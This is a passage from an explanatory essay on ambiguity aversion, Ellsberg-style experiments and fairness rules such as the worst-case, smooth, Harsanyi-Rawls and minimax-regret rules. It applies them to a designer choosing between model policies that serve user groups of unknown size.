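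With the larger set, the lowest chance of "black or yellow" falls from 2/3 to 0, while that of "red or yellow" stays at 1/3. You now plan to bet on red and follow through, but you have given up the choice the theory was meant to explain. You also act as if red's chance could be anywhere from 1/9 to 1, although you know that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. In the survey example, a rectangular set would let the teachers' share of users be anything from 1/9 to 1, although the contracts fix it at 1/3. The set also depends on which announcement you expect, so you would need a different set if you expected to learn whether the ball was red.

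In *Recursive Smooth Ambiguity Preferences* (2009), Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji do the same for the smooth rule. When all payoffs come at the end, the value at each stage is

φ⁻¹(Σ μ(w) φ(expected value of the next stage under w))

where φ⁻¹ converts the result back into reward points, and Bayes' rule updates μ after each piece of information. Because μ is a single distribution, this updating doesn't depend on anyone's plans.

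To apply this to the urn, let winning be worth 10 points, and suppose the urn has either no black balls or 60, with equal probability. Take the exponential φ with an ambiguity aversion of a = 0.5. The announcement "not yellow" raises the probability of 60 black balls from 1/2 to 3/4. A bet on red is then worth 3.89 points and a bet on black 2.57. Using these as the values of the next stage gives the column on the right:

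| Bet | Value if no announcement will come | Value if an announcement will come |
|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 6.67 | 3.79 |
| Red or yellow | 4.65 | 5.03 |

If you know that an announcement will come, you prefer "red or yellow" from the start, so you don't reverse your plan. But you would still give up 1.64 points, the difference between 6.67 and 5.03, to avoid the announcement. The announcement also lowers the value of "black or yellow" by more than 40%, although that bet's overall chance of winning is 2/3 either way. Under the recursive smooth rule, the value of a bet depends on the stages in which you learn the outcome, not only on the final chances.

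Mukerji is therefore right that ambiguity aversion doesn't have to lead to reversed plans. The objection about information is harder to answer. If the set of priors is fixed and rectangular, free information never does harm, but you may have to add priors to make the set rectangular only because you expect the information. With the recursive smooth rule, you can keep your original belief, but the aversion to information remains.

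In their rejoinder, also from 2009, Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that Bayesian theory doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. They credit Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with starting the debate on these questions, but they still criticize ambiguity aversion as an answer.

### Error or considered judgment

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also doubt that theorists need to accommodate Ellsberg's choices, because they think these are probably mistakes. In everyday life, someone who offers you a bet with unknown odds may know more than you do or be able to change the odds, so avoiding such bets is a good habit, but people may carry it into experiments where it doesn't fit. Chen points out in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* that typical experiments do resemble such situations, because other people know the probabilities that participants don't. This can't be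 the whole explanation, since many students also avoided the ambiguous color in Oechssler and Roomets's experiment with bouncing balls.

Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, found evidence of a different mistake. The experiment used four urns, each with ten balls that were red or black:

1. Five red balls and five black.
2. An unknown mix.
3. A number of red balls drawn at random from 0 to 10.
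4. All red or all black, with equal probability.

Participants bet on a color in each urn and stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The first, third and fourth urns all offer a 50% chance of winning, so anyone who accepts reduction, or "reduces compound lotteries", should price them equally. Of the 23 participants who priced them equally, 22 also gave the unknown urn the same price, so they were neutral toward ambiguity, while 113 of the other 119 were not. If failing to reduce known odds is a mistake, these results suggest that ambiguity aversion may result from it.

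The test requires exactly equal prices, so a participant who sets prices carelessly will fail both parts. This makes the two failures appear together more often. But other researchers have found a similar association among students and in a representative sample of Americans.

The link is weaker among people with more mathematical training. In *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015) compared students at an elite French engineering school with students from other fields. The four participants who reduced compound lotteries but were still averse to ambiguity were all engineers. Only 20% of the engineers were neutral toward ambiguity, compared with 37.5% of the others. For *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti recruited 84 actuaries at a professional congress and 125 Italian university students.

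| Participants | People not neutral toward ambiguity | Of these, people who failed to reduce compound lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| People on a Canadian campus (Halevy) | 114 | 113 (99%) |
| French non-engineers (Abdellaoui and colleagues) | 25 | 25 (100%) |
| French engineers (Abdellaoui and colleagues) | 60 | 56 (93%) |
| Italian students (Aydogan and colleagues) | 96 | 77 (80%) |
| Actuaries (Aydogan and colleagues) | 35 | 20 (57%) |

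The actuaries disliked ambiguity as much as the students did. Both groups valued a bet on a deck with unknown proportions about 19% less than a bet with a known 50% chance. For a deck whose proportions depended on a fair draw between two mixes, the students' discount was 14% and the actuaries' was only 2%. The groups also differed in age and experience, and the actuaries played for ten times as much money. Still, an inability to multiply probabilities doesn't seem to explain why people who work with them for a living avoid unknown odds.

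*Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), whose participants included policy makers, reports that most people reduce compound lotteries when the numbers are simple enough. It also found that attitudes toward ambiguity were more closely related to how people treated subjective probabilities in the second layer than to how they treated known ones. According to Abdellaoui and colleagues, Halevy found in later work that 20% to 30% of participants were still not neutral toward ambiguity after learning how to reduce compound lotteries. This supports both sides, since it suggests that instruction removes much ambiguity aversion but not all of it.

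*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) tested what happens when people think the problem through. One urn had 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and another had 100 that were green or yellow in an unknown mix. Participants made a single bet on white, green or yellow. In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa had pointed out that people can get around the unknown odds by flipping a fair coin and betting on green if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. This wins half the time whichever color is drawn, so it beats a bet on white, which wins 49% of the time.

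Some participants had a fourth option, in which the experimenters would flip the coin for them. Some also watched videos. One explained that betting by coin flip wins half the time whichever ball is drawn. The other explained that the chance of winning is unknown again once the coin has landed. When the coin was not an option, the videos asked participants to imagine one. The table shows how many people in each group of 44 to 60 bet on white.

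| Videos | Coin flip not an option | Coin flip an option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% |
| First video only | 27% | 29% |
| Both videos | 58% | 23% |

When the coin was an option, no standard model of ambiguity aversion allows a bet on white, and watching both videos made that bet less common. When the coin wasn't an option, the models allow the bet, and watching both videos made it more common. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that many people misunderstand the standard description, but that further thought moves their choices toward ambiguity aversion.

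The second part of that conclusion is less secure. The rise from 45% to 58% could be due to chance, and the first video alone persuaded some people to give up the bet on white even when they could only imagine a coin. Participants' considered judgment seems to depend on which explanation they have heard. When there was no coin option, 17% of those who watched videos said their preferences had become less clear.

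Some people avoid unknown odds even when no theory in this debate justifies it. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022), 18 of 27 participants made an Ellsberg-style choice in an experiment where the standard models of ambiguity aversion rule it out. That sample is small, but Jabarian and Lazarus found similar behavior in their much larger two-ball experiment. They report that its design rules out misunderstanding as the main cause.

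The popularity of these choices therefore only weakly supports the worst-case rule or the smooth rule, because many people who avoid ambiguity aren't following either one. The actuaries' choices are a better reason to take ambiguity aversion seriously. But a designer who writes down a rule and calculates its results avoids most of the errors in these experiments, and needs reasons for the rule other than how often people choose this way.

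### Training once and retraining

A designer who trains a single model and never revisits it has no later chance to reverse the plan. The argument about information matters only if the designer can collect more evidence before training, and then the designer can address it by choosing a complete plan in advance, including which policy to train after each possible survey result. The designer can still violate the sure-thing principle in ways that don't involve time, such as by letting the value of an older model affect the choice between Bold and Compromise. It is also still unclear where the set of plausible weights comes from.

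A trained policy can also commit to a random choice that a person flipping a coin might reconsider. In the example with A's share between 0.4 and 0.8, an equal mix of Bold and Niche (the policy that favors group B) had a lowest value of 5.5. If the designer flips a coin once to decide which of the two to release and it selects Bold, the lowest value is now 4, and the designer would rather release Compromise, whose lowest value is 5.2. But if the designer trains one model that answers like Bold half of the time and like Niche the other half, nobody can reconsider after each random choice.

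Retraining brings back the problem of reversed plans, because a team that follows the worst-case rule may want to abandon its own plan when new data arrive. Reversals are possible when policies favor different groups, as Bold and Niche do. They can't happen with only Bold, Compromise and Cautious, because the team then acts like a Bayesian with the most pessimistic prior about A's share, before and after any survey.

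The kind of data also matters. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) studies sets of priors that differ on the unknown quantity but assign the same probability to each possible set of data. The paper finds that the worst-case rule then keeps desirable properties of Bayesian theory when the decision maker updates every prior. Data from more raters in the same pool can fit this description. If 70% of the pool belongs to A, about 70% of the next batch should too, whatever the selection ratio. The batch doesn't change the plausible population shares, so it gives the team no reason to change its plan. In the urn, by contrast, the chance of hearing "not yellow" could be anything from 1/3 to 1. Usage records and surveys of random users are more like the urn, because their likely results depend on the population shares.

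A company that expects such data can write down before each round how it will respond to them, much as medical researchers fix their analysis before a trial. The plan works only if the company follows it, and breaking it may later be the better choice under the team's own worst-case rule. The company could instead adopt a rectangular set and accept extra caution, or use the recursive smooth rule and accept that the order in which data arrive can change its choices. The averaging rule avoids all these difficulties if the team can defend its initial belief and updates it correctly.

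## Fairness between groups when shares are unknown

So far, the main reason to choose Compromise over Bold has been that nobody knows how many users belong to group B. Many people would give the simpler reason that Bold is unfair to B's members, however many there are. These two reasons lead to different rules, which can select different policies.

### Inequality aversion and ambiguity aversion

A designer who dislikes inequality can apply a concave function h to each group's reward before adding the rewards up:

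maximize over π: Σ w_g h(R_g(π))

A point gained by a badly served group then counts for more than one gained by a well-served group. The smooth rule instead applies its concave function to the total, V_w.

Suppose a census shows that A's share is exactly 0.6. A designer who is averse only to ambiguity now has nothing to be averse to, and chooses Bold. A designer who uses the square root for h chooses Compromise:

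| Policy | V_w | Average square root of reward | Equal reward for everyone that would be as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 6 | 1.90 | 3.6 |
| Compromise | 5.8 | 2.39 | 5.7 |
| Cautious | 4.5 | 2.12 | 4.5 |

If the share is again equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, the inequality-averse designer can average these scores over the two values. As with the averaging rule, only the mean share matters, so the designer still chooses Compromise.

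Attitudes to inequality and to ambiguity are easy to confuse in the worked example, because a policy's value depends on A's share only if the policy serves the groups unequally. Raising the share by 0.1 changes V_w by 0.1 × (R_A − R_B), which is 1 point for Bold, 0.3 for Compromise and nothing for Cautious. With two groups, narrowing the gap between R_A and R_B therefore reduces both inequality and ambiguity.

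With three groups, the two aims can conflict. Suppose a third of users belong to A, and the others belong to B or C in unknown proportions. The designer can choose between two policies, Steady and Even.

| Policy | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Lowest V_w | V_w if the groups are the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Even | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3.67 | 4.67 |

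Steady has the same value however many users are in B, so an ambiguity-averse designer prefers it. But Steady gives A only 2, while the worst-served group under Even gets 3. If the groups are the same size, the average square root is 2.14 for Even and 2.10 for Steady, so the inequality-averse designer prefers Even.

A developer who trains a model for the worst-off group could therefore be acting out of fairness or out of extreme caution about the shares. A census would remove the reason for caution but not the concern for fairness. We can't always tell from the mathematics which motive lies behind a rule. For example, *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) derives a rule closely related to the smooth rule, including its exponential form, from an aversion to unequal opportunities.

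### Not knowing who you will be

In one tradition, a fair arrangement is one that a rational person would choose without knowing their place in it. In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being each member of society, with that person's circumstances and preferences. If the observer follows expected utility theory, they rank arrangements by average utility. For the users of a model, this average is V_w with population shares as weights.

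The philosopher John Rawls, who called the observer's position the "veil of ignorance", rejected the assumption of equal chances in 1971 because he thought people behind the veil have no basis for assigning probabilities to being one person or another. He thought they would therefore choose the arrangement whose worst position is better than the worst position in any other. Applied to policies, this is the worst-case rule over groups.

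Harsanyi and Rawls agreed that people should use probabilities that have an objective basis, so their dispute is about what to do without them. In *The ignorant observer*, Gajdos and Kandil (2008) built a model that leaves that question open. Their observer compares allocations, which specify what each person gets, together with an information set, which contains every probability distribution over identities consistent with the known facts. This set is given as part of the problem, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler inferred their set of priors from a person's choices.

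Several of the axioms resemble Gilboa and Schmeidler's, including uncertainty aversion and certainty independence. Three others do more of the work:

- Anonymity: only the levels of utility matter, and not whose they are.
- Restricted mixture neutrality: if two equally good allocations have the same worst case, mixing them brings no benefit, because neither hedges the other.
- Boundedness: everyone's utility has the same range, from the worst possible alternative to the best.

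The observer must also rank options as person i does if certain to be person i. Finally, impartiality means complete ignorance, so the information set contains every distribution over identities. Gajdos and Kandil proved that the observer then values an alternative y at

θ × min V_i(y) + (1 − θ) × (1/n) Σ V_i(y)

where V_i is person i's utility on the common range, n is the number of people, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the observer. Setting θ to 0 gives Harsanyi's rule and setting it to 1 gives Rawls's. Impartiality is compatible with both, so it can't decide between them.

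If we treat groups A and B as the two people, Bold is worth 5 − 5θ, Compromise 5.5 − 1.5θ and Cautious 4.5. Compromise wins if θ is below 2/3, and Cautious wins if it is above. Bold never wins because equal weighting gives A a weight of 0.5, which is below the 4/7 that Bold needs.

This result depends on treating 0 and 10 as the limits of both groups' utility, so the worst and best conceivable responses must count as possible alternatives. If only the three finished policies count, A's utility runs from 4.5 to 10 and B's from 0 to 4.5. Rescaling both ranges to 0–1 gives Compromise 0.45 for A and 0.89 for B, and Compromise then wins for every θ. Gajdos and Kandil accept that the common range requires a broad list of alternatives. They argue that two people who differ only in that one is disabled can both reach the same well-being if the list includes a situation in which neither is disabled.

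The result of weighting groups equally also depends on how we draw the groups. If we split B into two groups with identical tastes, Compromise's mean drops from 5.5 to 5, and Cautious wins when θ exceeds 1/2. Averaging over individual users avoids this, but that mean is V_w, which the designer can't compute without knowing the shares.

A more general version of the theorem allows partial information, which suits the designer better. If A's share is between 0.4 and 0.8, at least 40% of users are in A, at least 20% are in B, and the other 40% could be in either. The observer combines the lowest value in this range with the value at its center, where the uncertain 40% split evenly and A's share is 0.6. Bold is then worth 6 − 2θ and Compromise 5.8 − 0.6θ, so the observer prefers Bold if θ is below 1/7 and Compromise otherwise. An observer with a θ of 0.7 would choose Cautious in complete ignorance,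 Compromise given this range, and Bold given a census showing that A's share is 0.6.

This observer's concern for B therefore comes from ambiguity aversion. Ambiguity aversion protects the worst-off group only to the extent that the observer doesn't know the group sizes or deliberately ignores them. Someone who thinks B deserves protection even when the sizes are known needs either a reason to ignore them or a separate aversion to inequality.

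Gajdos and Kandil prefer a θ strictly between 0 and 1. A θ of 1 implies that the observer would be at least as happy to be the worst-off person for certain as to have no idea who they will be, and Gajdos and Kandil find this implausible. They argue against a θ of 0 by citing an objection that the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967. Suppose one allocation gives you a utility of 1 and me 0, and another does the reverse. Flipping a coin between them seems fairer than picking either, but Harsanyi's observer is indifferent. With any θ above 0, the observer prefers the coin flip, which gives each of us an expected utility of 0.5.

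They concede that the objection applies again if a third person gets 0 in every case. The coin flip still makes the two of us more equal, but it changes neither the minimum nor the mean, so their observer is also indifferent.

### From ambiguity aversion to equality

Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, assumes that people behind the veil consider several distributions of chances possible and give each a subjective probability. This is a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's on what people know. The argument also uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's principle that if you choose for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know, you should take the less risky option, within reason.

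To apply this principle to ambiguity, Stefánsson argues that ambiguity aversion is risk aversion about chances. For example, suppose you win $10 if a coin lands heads. One coin is fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, which are equally likely as far as you know. Your chance of winning is 0.5 with the fair coin and either 1 or 0 with the other. If you value a chance p of winning at √p, the bet on the fair coin is worth about 0.71, and the bet on the other is worth 0.5, the average of 1 and 0. Since reasonable people often turn down ambiguous bets, the principle requires ambiguity aversion behind the veil.

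The principle of Chance Neutrality holds that once you know what happened, it doesn't matter what the chances were. If a patient dies of kidney failure, for instance, it makes no difference whether they had a fair chance of getting the hospital's only kidney. Stefánsson proves that anyone who accepts Chance Neutrality must be neutral toward ambiguity, assuming they also value a gamble by its expected utility and let known chances guide their beliefs.

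Ambiguity-averse people therefore have to reject Chance Neutrality. Behind the veil, your chance of belonging to a group is that group's share of the population, so rejecting the principle means the value of a life can depend on how everyone else is doing. This rules out both ordinary utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to badly off people without comparing them to others, as the function h does. Stefánsson calls the resulting view Distribution-Sensitive Utilitarianism and regards it as a form of egalitarianism.

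The proof shows that the distribution matters, but ambiguity aversion doesn't clearly favor equality. Suppose a model either serves a user well, with a reward of 10, or is useless to them, with a reward of 0. Behind the veil, an ambiguity-averse person prefers a population in which exactly half the users are well served to a gamble with even odds that all or none are. If a population in which all are well served is worth 10 and one in which none are is worth 0, the half-served population must be worth more than 5. An egalitarian would usually value it at less than 5, subtracting something from the average reward for the inequality. Stefánsson's theory allows that judgment, but ambiguity aversion alone implies the opposite.

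Rowe and Voorhoeve (2018), in *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty*, treat aversion to inequality and aversion to uncertainty as separate concerns that sometimes conflict. On their view, a planner should improve people's prospects and final well-being, and reduce inequality in both. The planner may also be averse to uncertainty, but doesn't have to be.

In their main example, Ann and Bea will go blind without treatment. Each will have a lifetime well-being of 80 if cured and 50 if not. One treatment will cure both women or neither, and another will cure exactly one of them. Nobody has any information about the probabilities. If the planner uses alpha-maxmin with an α of 0.6, each woman's prospects are worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62 under either treatment.

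The difference appears when the planner considers both women together. The treatment with a shared fate avoids inequality, but its overall result is just as uncertain, so it is also worth 62. With the other treatment, the planner knows that one woman will end up at 80 and the other at 50, which is worth the average of 65 minus a penalty for inequality. If the penalty is below 3, an uncertainty-averse planner has a reason to prefer curing only one woman. However, aversion to uncertainty and aversion to inequality both favor a partial cure that is certain to give both women the same well-being over a treatment that cures only one.

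Jabarian (2020), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, objects that treating uncertainty as a burden can lead a doctor to choose a worse treatment. A patient needs two doses of medicine, which Jabarian represents as two draws from urns, with replacement. The patient is cured if the colors match. Two draws from an unknown urn match at least half the time, whatever it contains, while two from a half-and-half urn match exactly half the time, as in the two-ball experiment that Jabarian later ran with Lazarus.

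A doctor who treats any exposure to unknown odds as a disadvantage would get this wrong, but a doctor who applies alpha-maxmin to the whole treatment gets it right. The chance of a cure lies between 0.5 and 1, and with an α of 0.6 it counts as 0.7. The problem returns if the doctor chooses the second dose after seeing the result of the first. If the unknown urn produced a red ball, the chance of another could still be almost anything between 0 and 1. That counts as 0.4, so the doctor switches to the known urn, where the chance is 0.5. The doctor has again reversed the plan and loses the advantage of drawing twice from the same unknown urn.

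### An argument for neutrality

Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, argues that an impartial judge can't be sensitive to ambiguity at all. The argument uses three conditions:

1. Outcome Anonymity: if people swap their levels of well-being, the outcome is equally good.
2. State Dominance: an option that is at least as good however the facts turn out is at least as good overall.
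3. Pareto for Equivalent Outcomes: an option that is better for everyone is better overall, provided that the options don't differ in equality. It is enough that, in each state, one outcome is a reshuffling of the other or that both are perfectly equal.

Jocelyn and Kit bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn. Jocelyn wins if the ball is black and Kit wins if it is white. They can both use an urn known to be half black, or both use one whose mix of colors is unknown.

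| Ball in known urn | Ball in unknown urn | Winner if they use the known urn | Winner if they use the unknown urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Jocelyn | Jocelyn |
| Black | White | Jocelyn | Kit |
| White | Black | Kit | Jocelyn |
| White | White | Kit | Kit |

Exactly one of Jocelyn and Kit wins in every row. By anonymity, the two urns lead to equally good outcomes in each row, so by dominance they are equally good overall. But if ambiguity is bad for them, the known urn is better for both, so the Pareto condition makes it better overall. This contradiction means that ambiguity can't make their prospects worse.

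Bradley shows that the conditions require a prospect to be equally good for everyone who might face it, so it doesn't help to suppose that only one individual minds ambiguity. The argument then uses options under which everyone always fares the same to extend neutrality toward ambiguity from individuals to the judge.

These conditions are weaker than Harsanyi's and don't require the averaging rule. A designer can still apply a concave function to each possible V_w, as long as this is ordinary risk aversion that matches how good risky prospects are for the users. But the designer can't treat unknown odds differently from known ones. If A's share is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, the choice must be the same whether those odds come from a record of similar launches or from having no information. Under the smooth rule, the source of the odds could affect the choice.

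Anyone who wants to be both impartial and averse to ambiguity has to give up dominance or the Pareto condition. Dropping dominance would also answer Diamond's objection, since a coin flip could then be better than either of its outcomes. But the leading theories of ambiguity aversion, including the worst-case rule and the smooth rule, rely on dominance.

The Pareto condition may be easier to give up. In the urn example, the judge knows that exactly one person will win, so one could argue that the two players' uncertainty shouldn't affect the judge's verdict. Rowe and Voorhoeve criticize a stronger Pareto condition on these grounds. Bradley still finds it hard to see why an impartial judge should ignore a harm that both players suffer. The part of the condition that covers equal outcomes is more open to doubt, and dropping it could allow the judge to be ambiguity averse even if individuals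 are not. The judge would then have to explain the moral difference between two options under which everyone always fares equally well.

Stefánsson avoids the contradiction by counting chances as part of what people get. If winning after a known 50% chance differs from winning after an unknown chance, Jocelyn's and Kit's outcomes with one urn are no longer reshufflings of their outcomes with the other. Bradley, who developed this idea with Stefánsson, accepts it as a way for Bayesians to allow for the harm that uncertainty does. But Bradley's proof assumes that the well-being figures already include everything that matters, while Stefánsson lets the chances add to or subtract from the value of a given level of welfare. Stefánsson also imagines one cautious chooser behind the veil and ignores the risk attitudes of the people in the population, whereas Bradley's judge must respect what is good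 for each of them.

The idea that chances are part of the outcome is hard to apply to population shares. A useless answer is no worse for a user when the company is unsure how many other people share their tastes. The uncertainty is the designer's, and the rewards in the worked example don't include any harm from it.

### Caution on other people's behalf

Stefánsson cites the economist Marc Fleurbaey for the view that ambiguity aversion may not be reasonable when you choose for others, even if it is reasonable in your own affairs. Buchak's principle supports the opposite view when you choose for a single stranger. In her example, a patient needs one of two treatments, and it seems wrong to pick the riskier one without knowing how the patient feels about risk. If you do know, you should follow the patient's attitude.

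With several groups, there may be no option that is safe for all of them. Cautious protects B from getting nothing, but it gives A 5.5 points less than Bold does. A single person who accepts a lower average for a better worst case can benefit from the trade themselves, but here A's members give up points for B's benefit. The veil of ignorance makes the two cases look alike by imagining one person who might belong to either group, but A's members can fairly ask why they should accept a trade that only this imaginary person would make.

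A designer who knows people's attitudes may also override them. Jabarian considers a planner who knows that Ann would accept an uncertain treatment with a larger possible benefit. He sees no reasonable justification for imposing caution on her. Inequality aversion can cause the same problem. *Assessing risky social situations* points out that applying a concave function to each person's utility makes the planner more risk averse than the people themselves, even when there is no inequality.

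Suppose a new training technique is equally likely to give every user a reward of 10 or every user a reward of 0, while the existing model gives everyone 4. If rewards reflect how users feel about risk, they all prefer the new technique because its expected reward is 5. A designer who averages square roots to reduce inequality scores the technique at 1.58 and the existing model at 2, and so rejects the technique even though all users would get the same reward in either outcome. The smooth rule avoids this if the odds are known. If the even odds are only the designer's guess, the smooth rule can also reject the technique, even when every user would choose it based on the same guess.

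The designer can't simply match the typical user's attitude to ambiguity, because the Dutch survey by von Gaudecker and colleagues found no attitude that most people share. Any single attitude would therefore misrepresent the majority. Letting people's own judgments decide is also difficult. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts the classic result that, when people have different beliefs, a society that follows expected utility theory and respects every unanimous preference must let one person's preferences decide everything. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a similar result for people with sets of probabilities. Society can take everyone's tastes into account only if at least one probability distribution belongs to all of the sets. Two groups meet this condition if one thinks A's share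 is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the other thinks it is between 0.5 and 0.8, but not if the second range starts at 0.7.

Unanimous preferences may also deserve less respect than they seem to. Bradley gives the example of a plan under which Kit washes the dishes if it rains and Jocelyn washes them if it doesn't. Jocelyn expects rain and Kit expects a dry day, so both like the plan, but only because each expects the other to do the work. Similarly, all users might support a model that serves the larger group because A's members and B's members each believe they are the majority.

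In the worked example, users' attitudes to ambiguity give the designer little guidance. A member of A who knows their own tastes gets 10 from Bold and 7 from Compromise, whether A's share is 0.4 or 0.8. Only the designer, or someone who doesn't yet know which group they are in, faces any ambiguity. The designer could let a representative panel with real authority set the degree of caution, but its members would also be choosing for other people. If A's members ask why they have to give up 3 points, the designer can say that Bold would be useless to B, which would remain true even if a census established A's share. Citing uncertainty about A's share is a weaker answer, because it depends on an attitude to ambiguity that A's members may not hold and that, according to Rowe and Voorhoeve, nobody is required to hold.

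## What too much caution costs, and regret as an alternative

Protecting group B makes group A worse off, and too much protection can lower V_w at every share the designer considers possible. A designer who applies the worst-case rule over groups chooses Cautious, but Compromise has a higher V_w whenever A's share is between 0.4 and 0.8. The difference is 0.7 points at a share of 0.4 and 1.9 points at 0.8.

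### Dominated policies and lower averages

An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every possible state and better in at least one. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, writes that almost everyone accepts that people shouldn't choose dominated options. Here the states are the plausible shares, and Compromise dominates Cautious. A designer could defend Cautious if they also considered it plausible that A's share is below 1/6, where Cautious has the higher value, or if they cared about equality for its own sake, which V_w leaves out. But a designer can't defend it if they are only unsure of the shares and have good evidence that A's is at least 0.4.

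The worst-case rule over plausible weights doesn't have this problem. If one policy is better than another at every plausible share, its lowest value is also higher.

Even a sensible precaution can lower the expected value, calculated here at A's mean share of 0.6.

| Policy | Expected value | Expected loss compared with Bold | Lowest value for shares from 0.4 to 0.8 | Gain in lowest value compared with Bold |
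|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 6 | none | 4 | none |
| Compromise | 5.8 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Cautious | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Compromise is cheap insurance, since each extra point of guaranteed value costs about 0.17 points on average. With Cautious, each extra point costs 3.

### A tiny group that decides for everyone

Suppose a third group, C, makes up at most 1% of users, and its members rate Cautious 1 and both Bold and Compromise 0. The lowest group reward is now 1 for Cautious and 0 for the other two, so the worst-case rule over groups still chooses Cautious, but C's ratings alone now determine that choice. Even if Compromise suited A and B perfectly, the rule would reject it because Cautious gives C one more point.

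If there are 100,000 users, with 1,000 in C and 60% of the others in A, then choosing Cautious over Compromise gives C's members a total of 1,000 more points, and everyone else loses a total of 128,700.

Limiting C's share almost removes this influence. If C's share is at most 1% and A makes up 40% to 80% of the other users, the lowest values are 5.15 for Compromise, 4.47 for Cautious and 3.96 for Bold. The worst-case rule over plausible weights therefore chooses Compromise, as it did without C.

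Puppe and Schlag (2006) discuss the objection that the worst-case rule focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. They show that John Milnor's classic 1954 axioms for the rule still imply it if the possible payoffs in different states overlap. If the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all others, the axioms also allow people to ignore those states. A designer could ignore C without violating the axioms if C's members never got more than 1 and everyone else always got at least 4. However, ignoring an unlucky state of the world is easier to justify than ignoring people who are hard to please.

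### Group boundaries and noisy labels

The worst-case rule's choice also depends on how the company groups its users. Suppose the company records only age, not whether users belong to group A or B, and A's members make up 70% of younger users and 50% of older ones. Bold is then worth 7 to the average younger user and 5 to the average older user, Compromise is worth 6.1 and 5.5, and Cautious is worth 4.5 to both. The rule now chooses Compromise instead of Cautious, although no user's rewards have changed.

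Cautious loses to Compromise whenever A's members make up more than a sixth of every group, so broad, mixed groups lead to less caution than narrow ones. If every user were a separate group, the most dissatisfied person would determine the choice. Someone who wants a more cautious model therefore has a reason to argue for smaller groups.

Labeling errors have the same effect as mixing the groups. If A and B are equally large and a fifth of the labels in each are wrong, the people labeled B get an average of 4.6 from Compromise and 4.5 from Cautious, while the people labeled A get 6.4 from Compromise and 4.5 from Cautious. The designer would choose Compromise because of these errors.

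Small samples make the choice depend on luck. A group with 1% of 1,000 raters has ten members. If their ratings have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of the group's average is about 0.95, nearly as large as the one-point difference over which C overrules everyone else. Taking a minimum also tends to select averages that are too low by chance. If a policy is worth exactly 5 to each of 20 such groups, the lowest measured average will typically be about 3.2.

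Noise can affect training too, as with the hard-to-predict groups in group robust preference optimization. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) warns that a single very noisy data source can dominate the maximum loss, leaving the other sources with little influence on training.

### Caution applied to each prompt

A designer can also lose value by looking for the worst case on each prompt separately. Suppose users ask two prompts equally often, and the model has two possible responses to each.

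| Prompt | Extreme response, reward for A and B | Safe response, reward for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 10 and 0 | 4.5 and 4.5 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 and 10 | 4.5 and 4.5 |

If A's share can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, the lowest value of the extreme response is 4 on prompt 1 (when the share is 0.4) and 2 on prompt 2 (when it is 0.8). The designer therefore chooses the safe response on both prompts, and everyone averages 4.5. If the designer chose the extreme response on both, each group would get 10 once and 0 once, so everyone would average 5 whatever the shares.

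Taking the worst case separately for each prompt means assuming that A's share is 0.4 on one prompt and 0.8 on the other, which is impossible if the same people ask both. For any two responses, the lowest possible total value is at least the sum of their separate lowest values, and it is higher when the responses reach their lowest values under different weights. Adding more prompts of these two kinds doesn't help, because the designer still loses half a point on each one.

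Being cautious about each prompt separately can be reasonable if different groups of people ask the prompts. If A's share could be 0.4 among those who ask prompt 1 and 0.8 among those who ask prompt 2, the extreme responses would average only 3. A developer therefore needs to know whether the unknown shares are the same across prompts before choosing a training method.

### Minimax regret

A designer who finds the worst-case rule too cautious can guard against large mistakes instead of low values. Regret is the gap between a policy's value and that of the best available policy under the same weights. The minimax-regret rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

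minimize over π: max [V_w(best policy for w) − V_w(π)]

with the maximum over w in W. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) traces the rule to a 1951 paper by Savage.

At a share of 0.4, the best of the three finished policies is Compromise, with 5.2. At 0.8 it is Bold, with 8.

| Policy | Regret if A's share is 0.4 | Regret if A's share is 0.8 | Largest regret, shares from 0.4 to 0.8 | Largest regret, all shares |
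|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Compromise | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Cautious | 0.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

If the plausible shares range from 0.4 to 0.8, the designer chooses Bold, whereas the worst-case rule chose Compromise. If every share is plausible, the designer chooses Compromise instead of the worst-case rule's choice, Cautious. Only the ends of the range need to be checked, because the best available value is a convex function of the share and each policy's value is a straight line.

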